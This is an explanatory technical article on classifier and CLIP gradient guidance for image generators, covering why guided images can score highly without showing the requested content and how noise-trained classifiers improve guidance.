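# Adversarial images produced by classifier and CLIP gradient guidance

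## How an image generator follows a scorer's gradient

Gradient guidance is a family of methods for steering an image generator, such as a diffusion model or a generative adversarial network (GAN), toward a label or caption. A second network, the scorer, rates how well the current image fits that label or caption. The scorer may be an ordinary image classifier or CLIP, which compares images with text. The gradient of the rating gives the direction in which a small change to the image would raise the rating fastest, and the method moves the image that way, usually many times. Guidance is appealing largely because it doesn't require retraining the generator.

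An image's rating can rise without the image showing the requested content. In *FuseDream*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2021) started from a generated picture of a dog and adjusted the generator's input to raise CLIP's rating for the caption "A photo of a cat". The rating rose, but the picture still showed a dog, with slightly different colours.

### Gradients with respect to pixels

A 256 × 256 colour image is a list of 196,608 numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. A classifier turns that list into one number per class, so its output for "cat" is a function of 196,608 inputs. The gradient of this function has one entry per input, giving the rate at which the cat output changes as that input alone increases. Back-propagation computes all the entries in a single backward pass through the network.

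Training uses the same backward pass, but there the images stay fixed and the gradient changes the network's weights. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) instead froze the weights of a classifier trained on 1.2 million photographs from a 1,000-class version of ImageNet, a labelled collection. Starting from a blank image, they used the gradient to change the pixels until the output for a chosen class was high, with a penalty on large pixel values. The resulting pictures were somewhat recognisable, with several aspects of the class mixed together in each picture.

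In that experiment, Simonyan and colleagues maximised the raw output for the class rather than its probability. A classifier's probabilities sum to one, so the probability of "cat" also goes up when the outputs for the other classes go down, and an optimiser can raise it without adding anything cat-like to the image. When they maximised the probability instead, the class was less prominent in the images. Classifier guidance, described below, follows the gradient of the log-probability, so it can also raise the probability by lowering the outputs for other classes.

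Near a given image, the classifier's output behaves roughly like a weighted sum of the pixel values, with the gradient as the weights. The weights change farther from that image, so guidance methods recompute the gradient after every step.

### CLIP as a scorer

An ordinary classifier can rate only the classes in its training set. CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, released by OpenAI in 2021) accepts any caption. It consists of two encoders. One turns an image x into a list of numbers f(x), its embedding, and the other turns a caption c into a list g(c) of the same length. CLIP's rating is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

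similarity(x, c) = f(x) · g(c) / (‖f(x)‖ ‖g(c)‖)

It is 1 when the two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

*Generative Models* (2026) describes CLIP's training as computing the similarity of every image to every caption in a batch of N image-caption pairs, which gives an N × N table. Training raises the N diagonal entries, where image and caption match, and lowers the rest. The original CLIP paper, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), did this with 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. The only training signal is which caption goes with which image, so nothing penalises a high similarity for an image that resembles no photograph.

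Correct matches also score far below the maximum cosine similarity of 1, which leaves room for higher scores. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (2023), famous artworks and their true titles reached only about 0.3, though this was clearly above the value for random pairings.

### Optimising a generator's input

The older way to attach a scorer works on generators that turn a compact code into an image in one pass. Many of these are GANs, whose training pits the generator against a discriminator, a network that tries to tell its output from real images. (The word "adversarial" in the name refers to this contest and has no connection with adversarial images.)

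The best-known example is VQGAN, which Esser, Rombach and Ommer introduced in *Taming Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2020). It has an encoder, a decoder and a codebook, a learned list of vectors that serve as a vocabulary of visual parts. The encoder compresses an image into a small grid of vectors and replaces each with the nearest codebook entry, and the decoder rebuilds the image from the grid. The usual setting was 1,024 codebook entries and a 16 × 16 grid, so 256 codebook choices determine the whole picture. A discriminator applied to patches of the image keeps the decoder's output locally convincing. In the original system, a transformer, the type of network behind language models, learned which entries tend to go together and composed new grids.

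Crowson, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *VQGAN-CLIP*, let CLIP compose the grid. Their procedure starts from random values and repeats one loop:

1. The decoder turns the current grid z into an image.
2. CLIP embeds the image and the caption, and a loss measures the squared angular distance between the two embeddings.
3. Back-propagation carries the gradient of the loss through CLIP to the pixels, then through the decoder to the grid.
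4. An optimiser called Adam moves the grid a small way in the direction that brings the embeddings closer together.

The published experiments ran this loop 400 times per image. To edit an existing picture, the user starts the loop from that picture's grid. Choosing the nearest codebook entry is a discontinuous step with no usable gradient, so VQGAN copies the gradient across it unchanged, a method called a straight-through estimator.

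With G for the decoder, c for the caption, S for the scorer's rating and η for the step size, the update in its simplest form is:

z ← z + η · ∇z S(G(z), c)

The update changes the code slightly in the direction that most raises the rating of the decoded image. Liu and colleagues applied the same scheme to BigGAN, a GAN trained on ImageNet, whose code consists of random noise plus a vector for the class. This kind of update produced their dog image.

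The formula contains only the scorer's rating. The generator only determines which images the code can produce. For BigGAN these mostly look like photographs, so an image with a spuriously high rating can be a realistic picture of the wrong thing.

### Nudging a diffusion model

A diffusion model generates an image over many steps, and a scorer can act on each one. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, describe two processes that run in opposite directions. The forward process is fixed and takes an image from the training set to pure noise by adding a little Gaussian noise at a time. The noisy image at step t is a blend of the original image x₀ and random noise ε:

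xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

The number ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last, when almost nothing of the image is left.

The model learns the reverse process. In training, the program picks an image and a step at random, adds the amount of noise for that step, and has a network predict that noise. The error is the squared difference between the predicted and actual noise. To generate an image, the sampler starts with pure noise. At each step the network predicts the noise in the current image, a formula turns the prediction into the mean μ of a slightly less noisy image, and the sampler draws the next image from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and variance Σ. A basic sampler takes about 1,000 steps, but Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, used 250 for most of their ImageNet results and as few as 25 with a faster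 sampler. The sampler sets the overall layout in the early steps and fills in fine detail in the late ones.

At each step, subtracting the predicted noise from the current image and rescaling the result gives the clean-image estimate, which is the model's prediction of the finished image. Early estimates are blurry because the best prediction is an average over every image that could be under the noise.

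Noise prediction has a second reading, and guidance depends on it. For any distribution of images, the gradient of the logarithm of the probability density, ∇ log p(x), points toward more probable images. The diffusion literature calls it the score or score function, a name unrelated to the rating that a scorer returns. The predicted noise is the score function up to a negative factor:

∇ log p(xₜ) ≈ −ε̂(xₜ) / √(1 − ᾱₜ)

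Here ε̂ is the noise the network predicts. Moving against it therefore means moving toward images that are more likely under the training data. This direction is in pixel space, as is a scorer's pixel gradient, so a sampler can add the two.

Classifier guidance does this by shifting the mean of each step. For a wanted class y, Dhariwal and Nichol replace μ with:

μ̂ = μ + s · Σ · ∇ log p(y | xₜ)

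The last factor is the gradient of the classifier's log-probability for y with respect to the pixels of the noisy image. The guidance scale is s. When s is zero, the sampler runs unguided, and larger values give the classifier more weight relative to the diffusion model's own prediction. The formula follows from Bayes' rule with an approximation for small steps. Because the variance Σ is larger at noisy steps, a gradient of a given size moves the image most early in sampling, before the layout is settled.

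For CLIP guidance, Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021), in *GLIDE*, keep the formula and swap the scorer:

μ̂ = μ + s · Σ · ∇ (f(xₜ) · g(c))

CLIP guidance uses a gradient that increases the similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the noisy image and the caption. Classifier-free guidance, which later became common, needs no second network and instead uses the difference between the diffusion model's predictions with and without the caption.

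Unlike the latent-vector update, the diffusion update has a term that can counteract the scorer's gradient. At every step the model's own prediction moves the image toward what its training data make likely, and the sampler adds fresh noise, which can erase part of the previous step's guidance. This protection weakens as s grows, because a large enough scale lets the scorer's term outweigh the model's. Diffusion also introduces a difficulty, because for most of the run the scorer receives a very noisy image, and neither ordinary classifiers nor the public CLIP models were trained on such images.

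### Adversarial images

In guidance, an adversarial image is one that a scorer rates highly for content that people do not see in it. Liu and colleagues use the word for images with a high CLIP similarity and little relevance to the caption. In older research on attacks against classifiers, the term usually means a real photograph with a change too faint to notice. The sense used in guidance is broader and covers images that started as noise or as a generator's output, which can look like almost anything.

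At one extreme, *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) reports optimising an image's pixels directly, with no generator, toward the caption "a beautiful photo of the University of Cambridge, detailed". The result looked like pure noise. *CLIPMasterPrints* found single images that, for nearly all of the captions they targeted, had a higher CLIP similarity than pictures that really matched the caption. The FuseDream dog is the deceptive case, because the error is only apparent when the image is compared with its caption.

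A scorer can test only one of the definition's two conditions. The other, whether people see a cat, has to be judged by people or by a substitute that the optimisation did not act on.

### The usual measures of quality

Researchers mostly judge generators with automatic measures computed over thousands of images. Each measure relies on its own pretrained network. Dhariwal and Nichol think the measures in their study agree well with human judgement, but call them an imperfect proxy.

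The Inception Score is high when Inception, a classifier trained on ImageNet, labels each generated image confidently and the labels spread across all the classes. A generator that has memorised a few good pictures per class can still score well.

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares a collection of generated images with a collection of real ones, using the internal features that the Inception-V3 network computes for them. A lower score is better. FID became the default measure for image generators because it responds both to unrealistic images and to missing variety.

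Precision and recall measure those two faults separately. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside the region real images occupy in the feature space of a pretrained image classifier, and recall is the share of real images that fall inside the region generated images occupy. On ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels, the GAN BigGAN-deep had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.28, against 0.69 and 0.63 for Dhariwal and Nichol's diffusion model without guidance. The GAN's images were more often realistic but covered far less of the variety in the real ones. It also had the better FID, 6.95 against 10.94, so a model can have a good FID even if its images cover a narrow range.

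None of these four numbers depends on a caption. To measure how well images match their captions, researchers use the CLIP score, which is the average CLIP similarity between the two. It comes from *CLIPScore* (2021), which proposed it for judging machine-written captions of real photographs. The published formula sets negative similarities to zero and multiplies the rest by 2.5. *Guiding Image Captioning Models Toward More Specific Captions* (2023) computes the score with ViT-B/32, one of several CLIP models. A reader comparing CLIP scores from two papers therefore has to check both the scaling and the model.

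CLIP guidance adds another problem when the same CLIP model steers the generator and computes the score. The score then measures what the guidance was increasing, so the FuseDream dog would count as a success.

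## Why an image can score high without showing the requested content

A scorer takes a very large number of inputs from an image, and a gradient step changes them all at once. We can see why this matters in a scorer far simpler than CLIP.

### Small changes that add up

Take an image of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, the size that the CLIP model ViT-B/32 accepts. It has n = 150,528 values between 0 and 1. Let the scorer be a plain weighted sum, S(x) = w · x, in which every weight is either +m or −m. (Real weights differ in size, but equal ones keep the arithmetic short.)

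Now change every value by 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can store. If each value moves in the direction of its weight's sign, up for +m and down for −m, every change adds m/255 and the rating rises by

n · m / 255 ≈ 590 m

If a coin toss picks each direction instead, the contributions mostly cancel. Their sum is zero on average, and its typical size (the standard deviation) is

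√n · m / 255 ≈ 1.5 m

Both changes alter every value by 1/255, which is too little for a viewer to notice. The first moves the rating about 388 times as far as the second, which is the square root of the number of values, 150,528. The ratio grows with the size of the image and is only about 55 at 32 × 32 pixels.

Images filled with independent random values between 0 and 1 have ratings with a standard deviation of 112 m, so the invisible change shifts the rating by more than five standard deviations (590 m). This is only a rough comparison, because photographs are much smoother than random values.

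*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) made the argument and turned it into an attack, the fast gradient sign method. The method computes the gradient once and moves every pixel value by the same small amount ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. With ε = 0.25, it raised the error rate of a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%. The pattern added to the images had no recognisable connection with the shapes of the two digits. The change was visible in those tiny images, but for a photograph and GoogLeNet, a deep ImageNet classifier, a single step of 0.007 was enough to change the predicted class.

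The gradient of the weighted sum is w, so a guidance step moves the image in the direction in which tiny changes add up. Guidance also repeats this step tens or hundreds of times, and the update formulas don't limit the total change to 1/255 per value.

Ordinary testing doesn't expose the weakness. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the expected effect of noise on a weighted sum is zero. A scorer can therefore be accurate on noisy photographs and still respond strongly to a faint pattern that follows its gradient.

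Deep networks are not weighted sums, but the linear account assumes that their output is close to linear between an image and its adversarial version. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found much more non-linearity along the signed-gradient direction than along random directions. The linear example therefore shows that a large number of inputs is enough to produce the effect, but it doesn't fully describe how real scorers fail. Guidance depends little on the linearity assumption because it recomputes the gradient after every step, so each gradient only needs to be accurate near the current image.

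### One embedding, many pictures

CLIP also compresses the image before comparing it with the caption. ViT-B/32 turns the image's 150,528 values into an embedding of 512 numbers. For small changes to a given image, the encoder is approximately linear, so its embedding can respond to at most 512 independent directions of change. In at least 150,016 other independent directions, the image can change slightly while its embedding stays nearly the same. A target embedding therefore leaves the picture largely undetermined, and CLIP guidance constrains it even less, since it raises only one number, the cosine similarity between the image and caption embeddings.

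Fort and Whitaker (2025) point out in *Direct Ascent Synthesis* that some of the images that share an embedding are recognisable pictures and others look like noise. Their method restricts the image so that optimisation produces a recognisable one. Without some restriction, the optimiser usually produces one that looks like noise, and a measurement of how common such images are suggests why.

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from images of random values and used gradient ascent to raise each image's similarity to a caption under CLIP ViT-B/32 until it passed 0.6. A fitting photograph usually scores about half that for a simple caption such as "an image of a cat", and white noise scores about 0.25 for the same caption.

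They then estimated how many independent directions the samples spread over. Their main measure, the participation ratio, uses the variances λ of the samples along their principal directions:

d = (Σ λ)² / Σ λ²

One estimate of the dimension of a set of images equals 1 if all the variation lies along one direction, and the full number of inputs if the variation is equal in every direction. This estimate exceeded 135,000 out of a possible 150,528 for the high-scoring images and was about 20 for real photographs of the same kinds of scene. A different estimator, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 3,450 for the high-scoring images and about 45 for the photographs.

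Part of the first figure comes from the method, because the samples started as random noise, which spreads over every direction, and the ascent stopped as soon as it crossed the threshold. The result still shows that gradient ascent found high-scoring images from noise starting points all over the image space, without the samples having to converge.

A control experiment used the caption "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg", which has no content for an image to show. The high-scoring images for this caption spread over as many directions as those for real captions, with no statistically detectable difference.

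If high-scoring images fill so much of the space, one should lie close to almost any starting image. Salvatore and colleagues calculated this for a toy case, using an ellipsoid as the high-scoring region in a space of 3,072 dimensions (a 32 × 32 colour image). The squared distance between two random images is about 512. The squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is about 500 when the ellipsoid extends in only a few dimensions, and about 50 when it extends in all of them. A real high-scoring region need not resemble an ellipsoid, but the calculation fits what happens in practice, where guidance raises the score while hardly changing the picture.

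In *Unaligning Everything*, Salman, Shams and Liu (2024) used gradient descent on an image's pixels to shrink the squared distance between its embedding and that of an unrelated text. Most of their tests used ImageBind, a model that takes its image and text encoders from an open version of CLIP. They could match the embedding of every text they tried, including 992 short toxic comments, with changes to the image too small to notice. Very different photographs could also end up with nearly the same embedding, and ImageBind then put them in the same class. *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers* (2024) reports that very different images, including random ones, could be altered to match the embedding of one particular image.

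Researchers disagree about what such patterns are. Goodfellow and colleagues treat them as blind spots, where a classifier that works on naturally occurring images fails on improbable ones that its training never covered. Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that classifiers rely on faint patterns that predict the label in photographs, although people don't notice them. Fort and Whitaker take this second view of CLIP. It would help to explain why one adversarial image often misleads several classifiers with different designs or training sets, as Goodfellow and colleagues report. On either account, the pattern and the cat occur together in photographs of cats, but an optimiser can add the pattern alone during guidance.

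### The dog that rates as a cat

Liu and colleagues demonstrated the failure in CLIP twice, once with no generator involved and once inside a GAN.

The first demonstration applied the fast gradient sign method to CLIP's similarity score. Given a natural image x and a text, the method looks for a change δ, smaller than a limit ε, that maximizes the similarity between x + δ and the text. One signed-gradient step produced an image almost identical to the original but with a much higher similarity. The gradient thus points toward nearly invisible changes even when the starting image is an ordinary picture.

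In the second demonstration, an attempt to turn BigGAN's dog into a cat left the dog in place. BigGAN was able to make the change, since a second run from the same starting image quickly produced a white cat. That run raised CLIP's similarity averaged over randomly altered copies of the image. The plain similarity rose by about the same amount in both runs, so by that measure the dog and the cat were about equally good results.

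Restricting the search to a GAN's images might look like a safeguard, since an arbitrary noise pattern is not among them. The chain rule shows how far the protection goes. Let J be the table of how strongly each pixel of G(z) responds to each entry of the code z. The gradient with respect to the code is then

∇z S = Jᵀ ∇x S

Multiplying by Jᵀ removes the parts of the pixel gradient that BigGAN cannot produce. It keeps the rest, including shifts in colour and small changes in fur texture, whether or not they bring the image closer to the caption.

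The search adds to the problem because the similarity has many local maxima over BigGAN's codes, and Adam tends to settle on one near the starting point. Liu and colleagues regard this as closely connected with the first problem. A small adversarial change close to the dog already gives a high similarity, so the optimiser gains little by moving the long distance to a cat.

Diffusion models can fail in a similar way when the scorer is an ordinary network with no special training. In *NatADiff*, Collins, French and colleagues (2025) describe the typical result as a coherent picture that the classifier assigns to the requested class but that doesn't show it. The images they generated with and without this guidance were almost the same. They hypothesize that the diffusion model moves the sample toward natural images, while the classifier's gradient competes by moving it toward the nearest region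 with a high probability for the class. Because adversarial images often lie very close to natural ones, the sample can end in an adversarial region next to an ordinary picture, where it looks natural and still scores high. On this account, the diffusion model helps hide the failure by keeping the image natural-looking.

Some researchers deliberately generate images that score high for a class they don't show. Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, and Collins and colleagues keep the image's true label in the diffusion model but use the guidance equation to add a classifier's gradient for a different class. This produces realistic test images that the classifier gets wrong.

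### Why an accurate classifier can have a poor gradient

Training adjusts a classifier's weights until its outputs are right for the training images. Guidance uses only the gradient of the classifier's outputs with respect to the pixels, which training does not directly constrain.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, gave this gap an exact form. A classifier produces one raw output fᵢ(x), called a logit, for each class i, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

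log pᵢ(x) = fᵢ(x) − log Σⱼ exp fⱼ(x)

A class's log-probability is its logit minus the log-sum-exp of all the logits. Adding the same function g(x) of the image to every logit raises both terms by g(x), so the probabilities, training loss and accuracy stay the same. The gradient of each logit, however, changes by ∇g, and g can be any differentiable function. Two classifiers can therefore assign the same probabilities to every image and have completely different logit gradients.

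Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, cite this result as a reason to distrust classifier guidance and note that it also holds for classifiers trained on noisy images. However, classifier guidance follows the gradient of log pᵢ, in which g cancels, so the exact result does not affect that gradient. It applies directly to methods that raise a raw logit, such as the one Simonyan and colleagues used to produce class pictures.

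Srinivas and Fleuret make a weaker claim about the log-probability in an appendix. Adding a very fine ripple, ε · sin(m x), to the loss changes it by at most ε, but the ripple's slope can be as large as m · ε for every input value, and m can be arbitrarily large. With ε = 0.001 and m = 100,000, the loss is practically the same, but the slope can differ by 100 per input value. Such a ripple barely affects accuracy, but a sampler that follows the gradient mostly follows the ripple.

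Sahu, Banerjee and Wu (2026) proved a theorem about guidance based on this observation in *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control*. They constructed sequences of classifiers whose probabilities approach the true ones while the error of the guidance gradient stays constant or grows without limit. In a numerical example with 50 inputs, the true probability of the wanted class depended smoothly on the first input alone. They multiplied this probability by an oscillating factor, 1 + δ · sin(n x₁), over part of the space and raised the frequency n from 10 to 1,000 while shrinking δ.

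With δ = 1/n, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the classifier's probabilities and the true ones fell from about 0.002 to 0.0000002, while the mean squared error of the gradient stayed at about 0.34. With δ = 1/√n, the divergence fell from about 0.02 to 0.002, but the gradient error rose from about 4 to about 300. The squared length of the true gradient in this example never exceeds about 0.45, so by the end of the second case the classifier's gradient was almost entirely error.

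Sahu and colleagues also prove that if a classifier's log-probabilities are as smooth as the true ones for noisy images, a small error in the probabilities guarantees a small error in the gradient. The diffusion noise makes the true probabilities smooth, but a trained network's probabilities need not be, and they caution that some of their conditions may fail for typical deep classifiers.

These results show what can happen when someone builds the ripples by hand. Nobody has shown that ordinary training produces them. Srinivas and Fleuret themselves note that the gradients of normally trained classifiers look fairly orderly, which is surprising if training does not constrain them. But their experiments show that a classifier's accuracy is a poor guide to how useful its gradients are. They trained four versions of one network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with different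 extra terms in the training loss. They then generated images from each version by gradient ascent on a class logit, and measured how often a separately trained classifier recognised the intended class.

| Training of the network | Accuracy on real images | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| With a penalty on large gradients | 76.6% | 80.1% |
| With a term that fits the logits to the distribution of real images | 72.2% | 72.8% |
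| With a term that works against that fit | 74.9% | 16.4% |

The second and fourth networks differ by less than two percentage points in accuracy, but the separate classifier recognised one network's images almost five times as often as the other's. None of the four networks produced realistic pictures, and recognition was measured by a classifier, so even an 80% recognition rate doesn't prove that people would see the class. Oddly, the standard network's logits also implied that, on average, images with added noise were more probable members of their class than the original photographs.

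The log-probability has a further weakness, which follows from its gradient:

∇ log pᵢ = ∇fᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ ∇fⱼ

When pᵢ is close to 1, the sum on the right is almost equal to ∇fᵢ, and the gradient nearly vanishes. So once a classifier confidently assigns a wrong image to the requested class, its gradient does little to move the sampler toward a correct one. Srinivas and Fleuret note that noise left over from training easily dominates the gradient that remains.

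### Invisible changes, patches of texture and written captions

High ratings without the requested content come in three visible forms, and they don't all have the same cause.

The changes can be invisible, so that the picture looks as it did before, or as the generator would have made it without guidance. The dog is an example, and so are the images that Salman and colleagues matched to arbitrary texts. This typically happens when the optimisation starts from a finished picture or when a strong generator keeps the result close to natural images. Besides checking the image against the caption, a viewer can compare it with an unguided one from the same random start to see that guidance made no visible difference.

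An image may change visibly and gain textures related to the caption without forming the requested object. Fur or feathers may spread over a surface, or fragments of an animal may appear in several places. Simonyan and colleagues' class pictures, which mix several aspects of a class, are an early example. In Liu and colleagues' comparisons, BigSleep, an earlier program that combined CLIP with a GAN, tended to merge the flames and the dog unnaturally when the caption asked for a flaming dog. Fort and Whitaker show three images for one caption. Optimising the pixels directly gave a noise-like pattern, adding altered copies and several CLIP models gave some structure but no coherent scene, and their full method gave a natural-looking picture.

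The evidence for this form is mostly example pictures, and the cause is less settled than for invisible changes. A likely explanation is that the scorer reduces the whole image to a short list of numbers, and scattered fragments can raise the same numbers as a complete object. VQGAN is probably more prone to this than BigGAN because its discriminator scores patches, and patches that each look convincing may not form a coherent picture.

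**Written captions.** The optimiser writes words from the caption into the picture. Fort and Whitaker met this problem and dealt with it by changing the target. CLIP guidance can follow several captions at once by raising a weighted sum of similarities,

w₁ · similarity(x, c₁) + w₂ · similarity(x, c₂) + …

and a negative weight moves the image away from a caption. They added the caption "Optical Character Recognition" with a weight of −0.3, or −0.6 in some runs, to keep text out of the picture.

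A written caption differs from the other two forms because people can read it too. CLIP learned from internet images that presumably include many signs, covers and posters whose captions repeat the words in them. To CLIP, a picture of the word "cat" is a reasonable match for a caption about a cat. Making CLIP harder to mislead with faint patterns probably would not remove this response. Fort and Whitaker already averaged over three CLIP models and 32 altered copies of the image, and still used the negative caption.

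## Classifiers and CLIP models trained on noisy images

Training a classifier or CLIP model on images with the same kind of noise as a diffusion model's intermediate images can help it score them. Dhariwal and Nichol trained a classifier this way on the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and their derivation shows why classifier guidance needs one trained on noisy images.

### From Bayes' rule to a shifted mean

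Without guidance, the sampler starts each step from an image xₜ₊₁ and draws the next image xₜ from a Gaussian with mean μ and variance Σ. To generate an image of class y, it should draw from a distribution that also takes the class into account:

p(xₜ | xₜ₊₁, y) = Z · p(xₜ | xₜ₊₁) · p(y | xₜ)

Z is a constant that doesn't depend on xₜ. The formula follows from Bayes' rule and the fact that, in the forward process, the noise that turns xₜ into xₜ₊₁ doesn't depend on the class. So once xₜ is known, the noisier image xₜ₊₁ provides no further information about the class.

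The last factor is the probability of the class given the noisy image, but an ordinary classifier estimates the probability of the class given a clean image.

Sampling exactly from this product is usually impossible, because p(y | xₜ) is the output of a neural network. Dhariwal and Nichol approximate the product in four steps, following a method that Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues published in 2015.

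1. The logarithm of the Gaussian factor is a quadratic function of xₜ:

   log p(xₜ | xₜ₊₁) = −½ (xₜ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (xₜ − μ) + constant

2. A first-order Taylor expansion around μ replaces the classifier's log-probability with a straight line. Its slope g is the gradient of log p(y | xₜ) at xₜ = μ:

   log p(y | xₜ) ≈ (xₜ − μ)ᵀ g + constant

3. Adding the two expressions and completing the square gives another quadratic:

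   −½ (xₜ − μ − Σg)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (xₜ − μ − Σg) + constant

4. This is the logarithm of a Gaussian with the same variance Σ and the mean μ + Σg. Guidance therefore only has to shift the mean by Σg before the sampler draws the next image.

Multiplying the shift by the guidance scale s gives the update from the first section, μ̂ = μ + s · Σ · ∇ log p(y | xₜ). Suppose that for one pixel value μ is 0.50, Σ is 0.01 and the gradient is 2. At scale 1 the mean moves to 0.52, a shift much smaller than the standard deviation of the random noise that the sampler adds, which is 0.1. At scale 10 the mean moves to 0.70, a shift of twice that standard deviation.

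The second step assumes that the gradient hardly changes over the region where the next image is likely to fall. Dhariwal and Nichol justify this for very small steps, where Σ is close to zero and the region is tiny. A classifier whose output changes sharply over very small distances would violate the assumption at any practical step size. The derivation takes the gradient at μ, while their published algorithm takes it at the current image, which is close to μ when the steps are small.

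The derivation does not cover DDIM, a faster sampler that can run without adding fresh noise, because it has no Gaussian whose mean could shift. For DDIM, Dhariwal and Nichol use the link between predicted noise and the score function. The gradient of log p(xₜ) plus the gradient of log p(y | xₜ) is the gradient of the log of their product, so they change the predicted noise ε̂ to

ε̃(xₜ) = ε̂(xₜ) − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ∇ log p(y | xₜ)

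and run DDIM as usual with the new prediction.

### Higher guidance scales made the images better

The classifier has the same architecture as the half of the diffusion network that compresses the image, with a pooling layer at the end to produce the class outputs. At 256 × 256 pixels it has 54 million parameters, compared with 554 million for the diffusion model. Dhariwal and Nichol trained it on ImageNet images noised according to the diffusion model's schedule. They also cropped the training images at random to reduce overfitting.

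The first experiments in "Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis" used an unconditional diffusion model, trained on ImageNet without labels. If the diffusion model and the classifier were both exact, guidance at scale 1 would produce images distributed like real images of the class. In practice, the classifier gave the finished images a probability of around 50% for the wanted class, compared with 0.1% for a random guess among 1,000 classes, but the images did not show the class. At higher scales, the probability rose to nearly 100% and the images matched their class. Samples for the class "Pembroke Welsh corgi" were unconvincing at scale 1 and much more consistent with the class at scale 10.

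Dhariwal and Nichol then tested guidance on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels, using the unconditional model and a conditional model trained with class labels.

| Diffusion model | Guidance scale | FID | Inception Score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | none | 26.21 | 39.70 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Unconditional | 1 | 33.03 | 32.92 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Unconditional | 10 | 12.00 | 95.41 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
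| Conditional | none | 10.94 | 100.98 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | 1 | 4.59 | 186.70 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Conditional | 10 | 9.11 | 283.92 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

For the unconditional model, guidance at scale 1 gave worse FID, Inception Score and precision than no guidance. At scale 10, the FID was less than half the unguided value.

Dhariwal and Nichol report that they could raise the scale of the classifier's gradient tenfold without getting adversarial examples, so a stronger gradient does not always make an image more adversarial. If the gradient pointed mostly toward faint patterns, a larger scale would have added more of them. The direction of the gradient therefore matters as well as its size, and a scorer trained on noisy images seems to supply a better direction.

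They explain the effect of the scale with an identity:

s · ∇ log p(y | x) = ∇ log p(y | x)ˢ

Scaling the gradient by s is the same as raising the classifier's probability to the power s. If the classifier gives one image a probability of 0.9 and another 0.5, guidance weights the first 1.8 times as heavily as the second at scale 1 and about 357 times as heavily at scale 10. A high scale therefore concentrates sampling on the images the classifier is most confident about.

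The identity doesn't explain why the images at scale 1 failed to show the class. One plausible reason is that the shift was too weak to change the layout in the early steps, so guidance mostly affected details that the classifier responds to and people don't notice. Dhariwal and Nichol did not test this, but they did generate images from the same random starts at scales rising from 0 to 5.5. The classifier changed some of the images drastically and left others almost unchanged.

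"Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis" also reports an attempt to sharpen the diffusion model's own prediction by dividing the predicted noise by a number slightly below 1. This scales up the score function much as a guidance scale scales up the classifier's gradient. The images were blurry and smooth, with low precision and recall. The gain from classifier guidance thus seems to depend on the classifier itself, since sharper sampling alone did not produce it.

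The conditional model worked best at a moderate guidance scale. Raising the scale from 1 to 10 increased the Inception Score from 186.70 to 283.92, but it also doubled the FID and lowered recall from 0.52 to 0.32. The images became easier to classify but much less varied. At 512 × 512 pixels, the best scale Dhariwal and Nichol tried was 4.

They also computed sFID, a version of FID that uses features tied to positions in the image and so responds more to overall structure. For the unconditional model, guidance at scale 10 worsened sFID from 6.35 to 10.40, even though it more than halved ordinary FID. The increase could come from the loss of variety or from less coherent pictures, and the published numbers can't separate the two. Both measures also rely on Inception, which was trained on ImageNet like the guiding classifier, so the two networks might share some weaknesses.

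### Why noise makes a scorer smoother

Noise limits how steep the fine ripples described in the previous section can be. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, proved this for a loss ℓ that never exceeds C in size. Instead of ℓ itself, consider its average over many noisy copies of the image:

ℓ̂(x) = average of ℓ(x + σε), with ε drawn from a standard Gaussian

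The slope of ℓ̂ in any direction is then at most

C · √(2 / (π σ²)) ≈ 0.8 · C / σ

This holds even if ℓ jumps abruptly from one image to the next. The reason is that averaging moves the derivative from the loss to the smooth Gaussian density. The gradient of the average works out as

∇ℓ̂(x) = (1/σ) · average of ℓ(x + σε) · ε

The loss is at most C in absolute value, and along any single direction the Gaussian number ε has an average absolute value of √(2/π) ≈ 0.8. Multiplying the two and dividing by σ gives the bound.

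The slope is the change in the loss per unit of distance, where distance is the square root of the summed squared changes in the pixel values. With C = 1, the slope is at most about 0.8 at noise level σ = 1, about 8 at σ = 0.1 and about 80 at σ = 0.01. The protection is therefore weakest in the last steps, when the image is cleanest, the sampler fills in fine detail and a faint texture is most likely to survive. But the sampler's variance Σ is also small in those steps, which reduces the effect of a bad gradient.

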